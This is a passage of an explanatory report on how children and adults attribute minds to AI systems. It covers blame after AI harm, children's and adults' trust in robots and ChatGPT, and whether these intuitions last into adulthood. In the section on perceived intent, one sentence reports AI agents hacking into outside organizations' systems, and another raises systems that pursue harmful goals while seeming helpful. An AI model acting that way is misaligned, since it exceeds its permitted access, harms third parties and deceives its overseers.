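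In 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or victim. That figure fell to 27 percent after the researchers allowed for people who had scaled up everyone's fault in proportion. Victims assigned more of the fault can receive less compensation, so blaming the machine may cost the person it harmed.

### Three readings of a hurtful chatbot

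Suppose a ten-year-old tells a chatbot that nobody at school will sit with her. It replies that the others probably find her annoying and that she should leave them alone. How adults interpret the reply affects what they want done about it.

If they think the chatbot wanted to hurt the girl, they will see it as the culprit, and the natural response is to punish it or shut it down. Neither compensates her, and shutting it down protects other children only if the company does not train its replacement in the same way.

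On a second reading, the reply results from a design fault. The company may have trained the chatbot to be blunt, or released it without testing how it talks to lonely children. The company is then responsible, and could retrain the chatbot, restrict its use by children or pay damages. Carro and Lagnado begin with two American teenagers who died by suicide after becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. Their families blame the chatbots, but the lawsuits are against the companies that made them.

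A design fault does not rule out human wrongdoing. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a 2023 lawsuit that families of deceased patients brought against the insurer UnitedHealth. The families allege that the company kept using an algorithm that wrongly denied care because the company expected few patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm did not make coverage decisions. If the allegation were true, the bad intent would be the company's, whatever people thought about the algorithm's mind.

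The reply could also be an accident, a rare mistake that reasonable testing would have missed. Then nobody deserves blame, and it makes sense to correct the advice, support the girl and watch for similar replies. She might still deserve compensation. Nguyen and colleagues quote a 1944 opinion by the California judge Roger Traynor, who argued that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. A similar idea underlies strict product liability, which doesn't require an injured person to prove that the company was negligent. The European Union will apply it to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

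Most of the children Flanagan and colleagues interviewed would probably choose none of these readings. In a similar story, Alexa makes somebody cry, and most children said that Alexa did not do it on purpose but could have chosen not to. People describe carelessness this way, and some of the adult mock jurors also said that the AI had shown a lack of care. People usually tell a careless person to be more careful. A chatbot may apologize when a child scolds it, but even on this reading, a lasting improvement depends on the company that developed the chatbot.

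### Perceived intent, fear and actual goals

Nobody appears to have tested whether people who think an AI means harm are more afraid of AI. The nearest evidence is from *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), where describing an AI as more autonomous made people see it as more harmful. But autonomy is different from malice, and a person could fear a self-driving truck because it might make a mistake with nobody at the wheel.

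Studies of human wrongdoing suggest how perceived intent could increase fear. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes an experiment in which 55 people read about a man who diverted a river and caused a water shortage. They then briefly saw a list of the damages, which totaled $2,862. Those who believed he did it by accident estimated the total at $2,753 on average, while those who thought it was deliberate estimated $5,120. If the same bias applies to machines, an incident that looks malicious will seem more damaging than an identical malfunction. To test this, researchers could describe the same harmful act by an AI as deliberate, a design fault or an accident, and ask participants how much they fear AI and what rules they would support.

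Whether an AI actually pursues harmful goals is a separate, technical question. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 work on the accountability of autonomous systems, describes AI systems as functionally intentional when they pursue an objective, and sets aside whether they are conscious. The law can take a similar approach. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law often infers or imputes intent to allocate blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's inner state.

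The public could see harmful intent in a chatbot that produces a cruel sentence without pursuing any harmful goal, or miss it in a system that pursues one while seeming polite and helpful. Nguyen and colleagues note that in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organizations' systems. To learn what such an agent was trying to do, investigators would have to examine its instructions and the records of its actions, and test whether it behaves the same way when circumstances change.

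## Does seeing a mind in a machine make people trust it, and trust it in the right things?

People can rely on a machine without thinking it has good intentions, or any intentions. They can believe a calculator's answers, for example, without seeing a mind in it. People may still trust a machine more if it seems to think or care, but the extra trust only helps them if the machine is usually right about the kind of question they're asking.

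Suppose a girl uses a device that correctly answers 95 percent of factual questions but only 50 percent of questions about what a friend is feeling. She accepts 80 percent of its answers to each kind of question and cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. If she asks 100 questions of each kind, she will accept 80 factual answers, of which 4 are wrong, and 80 answers about her friend, of which 40 are wrong.

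Her trust calibration, the match between her reliance and the device's reliability, is poor in both cases. She relies on it 15 percentage points too little for facts and 30 points too much for feelings. An overall average would hide this, because the device is right 72.5 percent of the time across both kinds of question, which is not far from her 80 percent reliance. If a warmer voice persuaded her to rely on it 95 percent of the time for everything, her reliance would match its reliability on facts, but she would accept about 48 wrong answers about her friend instead of 40.

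Matching the percentages is only a rough standard, because how much she should rely on the device also depends on who else she can ask. If she has no other source of facts, she should accept all its factual answers, since most of the ones she rejected at random would be correct. If her mother is right about the friend 70 percent of the time, she should ask her mother instead of the device.

### Robots that think, feel or get hungry

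Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi used their lookalike robots, each described as having a different kind of mind or none, to test whether the kind of mind affects children's trust. Their three studies involved 287 children aged 6 to 9. In the first two studies, children rated each robot from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). The table shows average ratings from the second study, in which the researchers also told the children what each robot could not do and checked that they understood.

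| Question | Thinking robot | Feeling robot | Bodily robot | Robot with no mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How similar is it to kids like you? | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 0.52 |
| Would you want to be friends with it? | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.27 |
| How nice is it? | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 | 1.56 |
| How smart is it? | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 0.79 |
| Would you like to learn from it? | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 0.99 |

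Children liked a robot more and were more eager to learn from it when they were told it had any kind of mind. Some of that trust was misplaced. The children had just heard that one robot could get hungry and tired but could not understand things, yet they were about half a point more eager to learn from it than from the robot with no mind.

From about age seven, children rated the thinking robot smarter than the feeling robot, and the feeling robot nicer than the thinking one. The gaps grew with age because older children rated the other robots lower. For example, the thinking robot's smartness rating did not reliably change with age, while the ratings of the feeling and bodily robots fell. By nine and a half, children no longer thought that a robot that could only feel love or only get hungry was smarter than one with no mind.

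### Whose word do children take?

In the third study, 96 children chose between robots. Half of them saw unfamiliar objects and heard two robots disagree about what each was called. The thinking robot might call an object a toma while the feeling robot called it a modi, and the child decided which name was right. The other children heard that robots had put stickers, toys and cookies in a box for children who had none, and chose which robot's gift to copy without knowing how much either had given.

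When children chose between the thinking robot and the feeling robot, the odds of choosing the thinking one were about 2.5 times as high for names as for gifts. From age seven and a half, they chose the thinking robot's name reliably more often than chance, at an estimated rate of at least 63 percent. They had no reliable preference at any age when choosing whose gift to copy.

Children came to prefer the thinking robot to the bodily one for both tasks as they got older, reliably so from age eight and a half. When choosing between the feeling and bodily robots, they picked each about equally often. An ability to love apparently gave a robot no advantage over an ability to get hungry, even when the question was how generous to be.

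These results show that beliefs about a robot's mind can cause children to trust it, because the researchers decided what kind of mind each robot had. The results are weaker evidence about social trust. A child who doesn't know what either robot gave has little basis for choosing, so the children may have shown no preference only because they were guessing. The third study also used the original descriptions, which did not say what each robot was unable to do, so a child could have assumed that the feeling robot was clever too.

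The naming task also cannot show whether trust was well placed, since the names were invented and neither was correct. Preferring the thinking robot was reasonable, because the experimenter had said it could remember things and talk. Outside a laboratory, nobody gives a child an accurate list of a machine's capacities. The child has to infer them from how the machine looks and talks, which can mislead because a chatbot can talk about love as easily as about the moon.

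### A parent or ChatGPT?

Earlier research suggested that children limit their trust in technology to suitable subjects. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi cite studies in which children preferred technology for plain facts, history and questions about machines, but not for personal, emotional or moral questions. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman report that by age seven children often prefer technology to teachers, peers and other adults for science facts and current events. These children also often prefer it for predictions about the future, which is less reassuring because a device cannot look up what has not happened yet.

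A Swedish experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026 found that children also consult AI about other people. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds, according to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026). Each child could put a question to a parent on the phone in a nearby room or to ChatGPT's voice mode on a tablet, and only the chosen source answered.

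There were seven factual questions, seven personal ones and seven social ones. Factual questions included how far away the moon is, and personal ones included the child's first word as a baby. Social questions asked the child to interpret somebody's behaviour, such as what it means if a person looks at you a lot but says nothing. Scores for each kind ran from −7, if the child always chose the parent, to 7, if the child always chose ChatGPT.

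| Kind of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 2.23 | 2.09 |
| Social | 2.74 | 2.83 |
| Personal | −2.60 | −4.26 |

A score of 2.83 means choosing ChatGPT for about five of the seven questions. The children preferred it for social questions at least as much as for factual ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. On personal questions they preferred their parents, which suggests they were not choosing ChatGPT simply because it was new. One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

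That child's distinction was sensible, since ChatGPT could not have told anybody what their first word was. But a question about a silent classmate also depends on personal knowledge. A parent may know that the classmate is shy or that the two children argued last week, while ChatGPT can only suggest what such behaviour often means. The children seem to have treated the question as if it had a general answer.

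The experiment measured how much they relied on ChatGPT, but it can't show whether they trusted it too much, because the social questions had no answers that anyone could check. A list of common explanations may sometimes be more useful than a parent's hunch. To test whether children's trust matches accuracy, researchers could ask them about real classmates, ask those classmates what they had been feeling, and compare how often parents and chatbots were right.

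The experiment also leaves open whether mind attribution influenced the choices, because the researchers did not ask the children to explain them. A child might have chosen ChatGPT because they thought it understands people, because they thought it had read a lot about them, or because they were too embarrassed to ask a parent. The children had also chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes beforehand, and all lived in one Swedish university city.

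SmarterArticles reports that 82 percent of the children said ChatGPT could make mistakes, including 94 percent of the eight-year-olds. Yet only one of the 35 eight-year-olds thought their parent knew more than ChatGPT. Asked whether it could make mistakes, one six-year-old replied, "Yes, he just lied." The child had noticed an actual or apparent error but took it as a sign of bad intent. Seeing errors this way could lead a child to reject everything a chatbot says, when it would be wiser to learn which subjects it gets wrong.

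### What happens after a mistake?

Psychologists have a standard test of whether children trust an informant less after it makes mistakes. The informant first names familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly (calling a cup a shoe, for example). It then names an object the child has never seen, and the researchers record whether the child accepts the name.

Young children can be stricter with machines than with people. *Living in a digital ecology* reports that children aged three and four trusted robots and voice assistants that had been accurate and distrusted those that had not. They generally trusted humans, even inaccurate ones. Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans* describes a similar result among children aged three to five. The younger ones were more likely to accept information from an inaccurate human than from an inaccurate robot, while the older ones distrusted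 any informant that had been wrong.

Young children can be this strict without generally preferring to learn from people. Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, found that children trusted a robot over a human. According to Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, the children were three to six years old and had to choose between conflicting information from the two. Children can start out trusting a robot more than a person and still lose that trust quickly when the robot makes obvious mistakes.

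Children tolerate more errors from people than from machines, perhaps because they attribute more of a mind to people. If so, seeing a mind would make their trust a poorer match for accuracy, since a source with a mind is not necessarily more accurate. But young children also depend on adults and have learned most of what they know from them, which may be reason enough to overlook a few errors.

A better test is to compare children who hold different beliefs about the same kind of machine. In *Living in a digital ecology*, beliefs about an informant's agency explained some of the variation in how much children trusted voice assistants and humans. However, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi call the evidence mixed on whether seeing a mind in a robot affects how children respond to its accuracy.

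The naming tasks also make mistakes unusually easy to notice. A three-year-old knows that a cup is not a shoe, but cannot check a chatbot's explanation of why the sky is blue. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, children with a science question preferred to ask a voice assistant rather than another child. More of them also endorsed the assistant's explanation at first, and the quality of the explanation made no detectable difference. A child who stops trusting a robot because it misnamed a cup could therefore still accept a bad explanation from a voice assistant at home.

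Children can see a mind in a machine without thinking that it is always right. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, about half of the children said that a "SmartBot" could think for itself, but only 22 percent said that it always gave correct information. The study also tested how well children could detect AI-generated content. Children who attributed more human qualities to the bot did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.28), but this could have been chance. Children whose parents reported more technology use also did worse, and that correlation was stronger (−0.52). It does not show that using technology makes children worse at the task, but it does not support the idea that familiarity alone teaches them what to doubt.

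### Adults who take ChatGPT's advice

Adults' trust also depends on what kind of mind they see in a machine. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. Either before or after the quiz, they rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear.

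Participants rated ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience on average. When its supposed choice conflicted with theirs, they switched 58 percent of the time. Those who rated it more intelligent switched more often, by about 3 percentage points for each additional 10 points in the rating (coefficient 0.31, uncertainty range 0.15 to 0.46).

People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT took its advice less often. The coefficient was −1.04, which looks larger than the one for intelligence but is much less certain, with an interval from −2.04 to −0.04. Because the statistical model also allowed the effect of each rating to depend on the other, this coefficient probably describes someone who attributed almost no intelligence to ChatGPT, and the decline would be less steep for a typical participant. Colombatto and colleagues call the relationship weak and suggest that people may expect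 an emotional AI to be biased or unpredictable.

People who think ChatGPT is conscious do not appear to take more of its advice, which was the researchers' main question. A separate rating of consciousness had a correlation of −0.10 with taking advice, and the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. But people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). Measuring only trust would therefore have suggested that these people rely on ChatGPT more.

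These are correlations, so they do not show that seeing intelligence in ChatGPT caused people to take its advice. Someone who had found ChatGPT useful at work might both rate it as intelligent and be willing to follow its advice. The quiz was also about facts, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion might matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health.

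### More advice, but no more right answers

The quiz also shows that trusting advice more does not always improve people's answers. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for participants' own first answers. Each question had only two options, so whenever a participant and the advice disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Because the two were about equally accurate overall, the advice was right in only about half of those cases, and switching to it was about as likely to hurt as to help. Participants' final answers were still right 63 percent of the time.

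Participants who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT therefore tended to accept more advice that did not help. Those who happened to receive more accurate advice were not reliably more willing to accept it. Participants also did not become more cautious as the quiz went on, switching 57 percent of the time in the first half and 60 percent in the second.

These participants had reason to trust the advice. They believed it came from ChatGPT, which would have been far more accurate on countries' populations than the average quiz-taker. They also had little chance to discover the errors, because the experiment gave feedback only on whether they remembered ChatGPT's last choice. If the advice had really come from ChatGPT, participants might have relied on it too little, since they rejected about four in ten of the answers that differed from their own.

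### What a voice adds

Experiments that change only how a machine communicates give clearer evidence of misplaced trust. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested a language model's answers to questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking, varying whether the model had a computer-generated voice and whether it used the word "I". Adding a voice made people attribute more human characteristics to the model and trust its information more. In some contexts, people also rated the information as more accurate and less risky when the model used "I".

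A voice does not make advice about medication more accurate. If people's trust was too low, the voice could have brought it closer to the right level, but only by luck, since it would raise trust in a bad answer too. The experiment also does not prove that people trusted the model because they saw more of a mind in it, as a voice might seem professional or be easier to follow than text.

What people say about a system's accuracy may also exaggerate how much its humanlike features change their behaviour. Colombatto and colleagues cite research in which such features affected the trust people reported more than the trust they showed in their decisions, which depended more on how accurate the advice was. Other research they cite found that people who saw a system make mistakes were slower to lower their trust in it if it was humanlike. Humanlike design may therefore be most harmful when a system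 that people already rely on starts to fail.

### How children and adults differ

Both children and adults tend to trust a machine more on factual questions if they think it can reason and remember. The children's results are better evidence that this belief increases trust, while the adults' results are better evidence of actual reliance, because the adults had to decide whether to give up their own answer.

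Children and adults differ most clearly in how they respond to machines that seem to have feelings. Children aged six to nine were more willing to learn from a robot that could feel than from one with no mind, though this gap shrank with age. Adults who saw more feeling in ChatGPT took slightly less of its advice. People may learn to treat emotion as irrelevant to factual knowledge, and later as a reason for doubt. But the children compared imaginary robots while the adults judged a real product, so the difference may not be due to age.

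Children's doubts about a machine's feelings do not seem to make them doubt its answers. Older children attribute less feeling to machines than younger ones, but the Swedish eight-year-olds were about as willing as the six-year-olds to consult ChatGPT about facts and other people. Adults in the population quiz saw almost no feeling in ChatGPT and still usually deferred to it when they disagreed with it. *Measuring Users' Trust in VIA Responses* (Kang and Rau, 2025) compared 100 children aged 6 to 11, 100 adults aged 22 to 59 and 100 older adults, and found that the younger adults generally had high trust in a voice assistant's answers.

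People may trust a device without seeing a mind in it. Girouard and Gelman taught children and adults about tracking devices that attach to a backpack or a dog's collar. Children under about 11 thought almost entirely about finding lost things and expressed no unease about somebody tracking another person's belongings, while adults consistently objected. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center article gives similar results for a stranger looking at someone's online photos. The adults were more cautious because they thought about what other people might do with the information, a concern that doesn't depend on whether the device can think or feel.

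Seeing a mind in a machine can therefore increase trust, but there is little evidence that it helps people trust the machine about the right things. It could help when what they believe about the machine's mind is accurate and relevant to the question. A child who thinks a chatbot remembers many facts has a good reason to ask it about the moon, but thinking it cares about her gives her no good reason to believe its claims about a classmate it has no information on. This matters for AI toys that talk like friends, because they can sound caring even when they are wrong.

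## Do childhood intuitions about machines last into adult life?

A girl who believes at six that her talking toy cares about her may drop the belief by ten, or keep some of it for life. Nobody yet knows which is more common. Reinecke and colleagues found that adults see less feeling in a robot than children do. People may grow out of the belief, but comparing children with adults at one time cannot show that anyone did.

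### One gap, three explanations

A survey in 2026 might find that 60 percent of six-year-olds say a talking machine can feel, compared with 20 percent of 26-year-olds. One possible explanation is that people lose the belief as they grow older. Another is that children born around 2020 are more likely to hold it than people born around 2000 ever were, and may keep it as adults. A third is a period effect, a difference caused by when the survey took place. For instance, a craze for talking toys in 2026 might make children more likely to say yes for a few years. The table gives hypothetical percentages for each explanation, including the results of a repeat survey in 2046.

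| Explanation | Six-year-olds in 2026 | 26-year-olds in 2026 | The same children at 26, in 2046 | New six-year-olds in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing older | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Being born later | 60 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| A craze in 2026 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The 2026 figures are the same in every row, so researchers cannot tell from the survey which explanation is right. Following the same children to 2046 would show whether they had kept the belief. If they had lost it, researchers would also need to question new six-year-olds to find out whether the cause was growing up or the end of the craze.

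Some period effects change everybody's answers equally. These create no gap between children and adults tested in the same year, but they can distort a comparison between children tested in 2026 and adults tested in 2016. Statistical methods cannot fully solve this problem, because age is the year of testing minus the year of birth, and changing one of the three always changes at least one of the others.

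Averages can also miss differences between people that last into adulthood. Every child in a class might attribute less feeling to machines as an adult, while those who attributed the most at six still attribute more than their former classmates. A person's answers at six would then help predict their adult views, even though the typical belief had faded.

Most of the evidence on children comes from studies that met each child only once. Dong and colleagues questioned the same children twice, but only before and after a nine-week programme. Few of the chatbot studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed followed children over time, and none could yet have followed them into adulthood. A child who was six when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 is about ten now.

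### Early ideas about nature

The main argument that childhood intuitions persist comes from research on how people think about nature. Young children tend to say that moving objects are alive and that plants are not. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, tested whether adults have given up these ideas. They showed students words in rapid succession and recorded how quickly and accurately the students judged whether each thing was alive. The words named plants, animals, still and moving artifacts such as brooms and trucks, and still and moving natural things such as boulders and rivers.

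The students were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals. Among non-living things, they had more trouble with moving things than with still ones, and with natural things than with artifacts. The researchers then tested biology professors at Yale and Johns Hopkins who, according to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*, had taught for 25 years on average. The professors had less trouble with plants than the students did, but still more than they had with animals. They did no better than the students with non-living things.

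Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, looked for the same effect in ten subject areas, from fractions to astronomy. They asked 65 students to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Children's and scientific ideas agree on half of the statements and disagree on the other half. For example, they agree that fish are alive and rocks are not, but a young child may also think the sun is alive and coral is not.

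In the subject that included these examples, students correctly judged 94 percent of the statements that fit childhood ideas and 71 percent of those that contradict them. They took about 2.8 seconds over the first kind and 3.4 over the second. Students made more errors on the contradicting statements in all ten subjects. They were also reliably slower on them in eight, even when the researchers counted only correct answers. This suggests that even students who knew the science had to overcome a competing idea, although they may also have hesitated because the statements were less familiar, since people hear about live fish more often than live coral.

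According to Scientific American, a larger 2012 study by the same researchers tested 150 students on 200 such statements. Shtulman and Young summarize its result in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* with an example: people are slower and less accurate at judging that bubbles have weight than that bricks do. An Occidental College article quotes Shtulman's conclusion that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" people's first intuitions.

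If childhood ideas about machines work the same way, they may influence adults only a fairly small amount. Shtulman and Valcarcel found a delay of about 0.4 seconds for topics on which people usually revise their ideas before age ten, compared with 0.5 seconds for topics on which they do so later. Much of the decline in how much mind children attribute to machines also happens before ten.

Studies of older people provide another kind of evidence. Shtulman and Valcarcel cite research in which adults with Alzheimer's disease accepted explanations that young children also accept, such as the idea that rain exists to give plants and animals water to drink. Harvard Magazine reports that even healthy adults aged 65 to 81 often judged airplanes, watches and bicycles to be alive because they moved. One explanation is that the childhood idea never disappeared and older people find it harder to suppress.

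However, none of these studies tested the same people as children. The researchers infer that the ideas lasted from the resemblance between adults' errors and children's. Adults might hesitate over whether a river is alive because movement is often a good clue to life, regardless of what they believed as children. Hesitation also need not affect considered opinions. A biology professor who hesitates over the word "oak" does not doubt that oaks are alive, and people can take time to think about whether the law should protect robots.

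### Quick judgments about robots

The nearest equivalent for machines is a study by Spatola and Chaminade (2022), *Cognitive load increases anthropomorphism of humanoid robot*. Cognitive load is the mental effort a person is already using, for example to remember a list of numbers. People attributed more human qualities to a humanoid robot when that load was higher. *Effects of Cognitive Load Variation on Anthropomorphism* explains the finding by two coexisting processes. People may respond to the robot's humanlike appearance at once, then correct that response if they have attention to spare.

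The quick response fits the idea that a childhood intuition about machines survives, but it could also come from the decades adults have spent working out what other people think and feel. When they are busy, they may apply the same habits to anything with a face.

Implicit association tests have a similar limitation. They measure how quickly people pair pictures of robots or humans with words for mental capacities, which may reveal associations that people would not report in a questionnaire. But an association between robots and feelings could have come from a film someone saw last year rather than from childhood.

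A closer copy of Shtulman and Valcarcel's method would include statements on which children and adults agree, such as "a smart speaker can play music" and "a smart speaker can eat soup". It would mix these with statements that young children are more likely than adults to accept, such as "a smart speaker can get upset". If adults took longer to reject the statement about getting upset than the one about eating soup, they might still be suppressing an early intuition. Researchers should also test 70-year-olds, who had no talking machines at home as children. If they hesitated as much as younger adults, the cause would more likely be a general human tendency than early contact with machines.

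Without such results, the argument from plants and rivers to robots is only an imperfect analogy. People recognize artifacts as lifeless more easily than natural things. Rissman and Liu's *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid* gives the example that people are faster and more accurate with slippers and bicycles than with caves and oceans. That might make it easy to dismiss the idea of a robot's mind, although some robots, unlike slippers, can talk. Judging whether something is alive is also different from judging whether it has a mind, and even children often say that machines think but are not alive.

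Rissman and Liu's study is still useful for future research on whether childhood intuitions persist. They tested 169 Americans twice and found that individuals' scores were reliable, so some adults consistently have more difficulty than others. If a similar test of intuitions about machine minds were equally reliable, researchers could compare adults' scores with what the same people had said as children.

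### Adults who were children when Siri arrived

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) found that older adults saw more mind in a language model than young adults did. If childhood contact with talking machines made people see more mind in them for life, young adults would see more, because older adults had no such contact as children. The researchers reanalyzed data from 1,485 US adults in the experiment reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. Each participant sent 20 ready-made questions to a simulated language model and rated the accuracy of its prepared answers. Participants then rated the system's trustworthiness and scored it on five scales, such as machine-like to human-like and unconscious to conscious. The researchers added these five scores to give an anthropomorphism score out of 25.

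The table compares each generation with the average of all four. The last two columns show how much higher or lower each group's odds of giving a better rating were.

| Generation | Age when tested | Anthropomorphism score | Trustworthiness of the system | Accuracy of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 18–26 | 1.14 points lower | 36% lower | 24% lower |
| Millennials | 27–42 | 0.46 points higher | No clear difference | 38% higher |
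| Gen X | 43–57 | No clear difference | 24% higher | 20% higher |
| Baby Boomers | 58–77 | 0.47 points higher | No clear difference | 20% lower |

Gen Z scored the system about 1.6 points lower than Baby Boomers did, a modest difference on this measure. The score also includes competence and naturalness, which are not the same as having a mind. But Gen Z also rated the system as less conscious, and consciousness was the only individual scale on which the generations still differed reliably after the researchers controlled for education, race, ethnicity and gender.

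Baby Boomers saw the system as more human than average but rated its answers as less accurate, so trust did not simply follow anthropomorphism. As far as the researchers knew, all the answers were correct, so the extra doubts of Gen Z and Baby Boomers did not bring their trust closer to the system's actual accuracy. Gen Z's caution also varied by topic. Younger participants were more likely than older ones to say they would check answers about cooking, travel and careers, but less likely to check answers about health and medication.

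When voice assistants arrived, nearly all the Gen Z participants were probably past the age at which children see the most mind in machines. The age bands match the usual birth years for each generation if the researchers collected the data in 2023, which would mean that these participants were born between about 1997 and 2005. They would have been roughly 6 to 14 when Apple launched Siri in October 2011, and 9 to 17 when Amazon launched Alexa in late 2014. People who talked to Alexa at four were still children when the researchers collected the data, and the oldest are about 16 now.

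The study therefore did not test what happens to children who grow up with talking machines from the start. It also did not measure what participants had believed as children or how much they had used such machines. Perhaps they first used Siri at ten, found that it often misunderstood them, and have been sceptical ever since. That would also be a lasting effect of childhood, but it would lead them to see less mind in machines.

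Gen Z's scepticism may also be due to their age. Kahn and colleagues raised the same possibility about the sceptical 15-year-olds who met Robovie. Mubashir, Moraski and colleagues (2026) found in *Anthropomorphism in AI Companion Communities* that adults anthropomorphized chatbots more than teenagers did. People may see the least mind in machines in their teens and early twenties, and more as they get older. The older adults who judged moving bicycles to be alive also suggest that ageing could increase anthropomorphism.

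Cohn and colleagues tried to separate generation from age by comparing two kinds of statistical model. One treated the generations as four separate groups, and the other assumed a steady change with each year of age. For the total anthropomorphism score, the model with separate groups fitted slightly better, which the researchers say is consistent with shared experiences shaping each generation. But the better fit shows only that the relationship is not a straight line. If anthropomorphism is low in people's early twenties and levels off later, separate groups would also fit better, even if every generation went through the same change. On the scale from machine-like to human-like, the model with steady change fitted better.

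The researchers suggest that young adults know more about the errors AI makes because they have had more contact with it. If so, their scepticism could have developed in the months before the experiment. Other research on age and trust is mixed. Cohn and colleagues cite a study in which Gen Z found a customer service chatbot less empathetic and less trustworthy than Millennials did, but another in which people aged 13 to 24 trusted voice assistants more than people aged 40 to 60 did.

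### What a five-minute video can change

If childhood intuitions firmly fixed adults' beliefs, a short video should make little difference. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes more fully the experiment in which 470 adults either watched a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The three videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how language models learn from data.

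Only the companion video changed how much mind people attributed to language models. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who watched it rated the models' cognitive capacities, such as remembering, at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 for everyone else. For emotional capacities, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62. Ratings of bodily capacities, such as getting tired, hardly differed (1.14 and 1.12). The overall effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities, out of 40, that the video had mentioned, so participants had not simply repeated what they heard.

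Adults' beliefs about AI can therefore shift by about half a point within minutes. Tracing an adult's answer to childhood is risky, since something they watched that morning could explain part of it. But the video did not change the overall pattern. Even people who had just heard language models described as companions thought that the models were much better at thinking than at feeling, and that they had almost no bodily sensations. Childhood could have helped form that pattern, but adults could also have reached it by using the technology.

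The machine video did not reduce how much mind people attributed to language models. The bodily ratings had little room to fall, but the cognitive ratings had plenty. Adults may already think of language models as machines that can remember and reason, so learning how they work would give them no reason to change those ratings. Or a few minutes of explanation may not be enough to weaken a long-held intuition. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the researchers did not ask participants what they used to believe.

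The researchers also measured beliefs in the same session as the video, so the effect may have disappeared by the next day. In August 2025, nine months after the first experiment, they found the same effect in a new group of 604 adults. This shows that the video can influence other people, but not whether the original participants still held the beliefs it had encouraged.

A belief can also be flexible and still come from childhood. If two women start at 2 and 4 on the scale because of what they learned as girls, and a video raises both ratings by half a point, they still differ by two points. To test for this, researchers would need to know what people believed as children, show them the videos as adults, and question them again some months later.

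### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most direct study would question the same people at 6, 10, 16 and 26, and add a new group of six-year-olds each time. It would ask about familiar machines, new ones and animals, and record how much each person currently uses AI. The evidence for lasting influence would be strong if the six-year-olds who saw the most feeling in machines still saw more than their peers at 26, even after researchers allowed for current AI use and a general tendency to see feelings in everything. Parents would need to answer the same questions, because they may influence their children's views at both ages.

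An experiment would provide better evidence of cause. Researchers could randomly assign some children to lessons about what machines lack, then compare them with the other children ten or twenty years later. If the groups' beliefs about machines still differed, the lessons would have had a lasting effect.

Childhood intuitions would seem unlikely to have a lasting influence if people's answers at six had almost no relation to their answers at 26, and if adults who grew up with Alexa attributed about as much mind to machines as similar adults who did not. But such a weak relation between the two sets of answers would count as evidence only if the children's answers were reliable. If a six-year-old says that a robot gets sad and denies it two weeks later, the answers will predict little about adulthood even if early beliefs last. Researchers should therefore question each child twice within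 a few weeks at the start of the study.

Researchers might get a first result without waiting twenty years by following up children from earlier studies. The children in Bernstein's 2006 thesis were between four and seven when they answered questions about a humanoid robot, so they are now at least 24. The youngest children who met Robovie are now at least 23. If the original researchers kept contact details and have permission to use them, they could ask some of the same questions again. The original studies had only 60 and 90 children, so a follow-up would probably miss a weak link between childhood and adult beliefs, but it could detect a strong one.

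## What do adults believe about AI minds, and what do they want done?

Few US adults are convinced that AI can already feel, but most want its development slowed. Surveys can show how common each view is, and sometimes whether people who hold one tend to hold the other, but not whether these views began in childhood. The main surveys are American, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

### How many adults think AI is already sentient?

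The fullest series of answers comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a donor-funded research group, began in 2021. In the latest wave with published results, from November and December 2024, 17 percent of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45 percent said they did not, and 38 percent were not sure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). The institute ran a further wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

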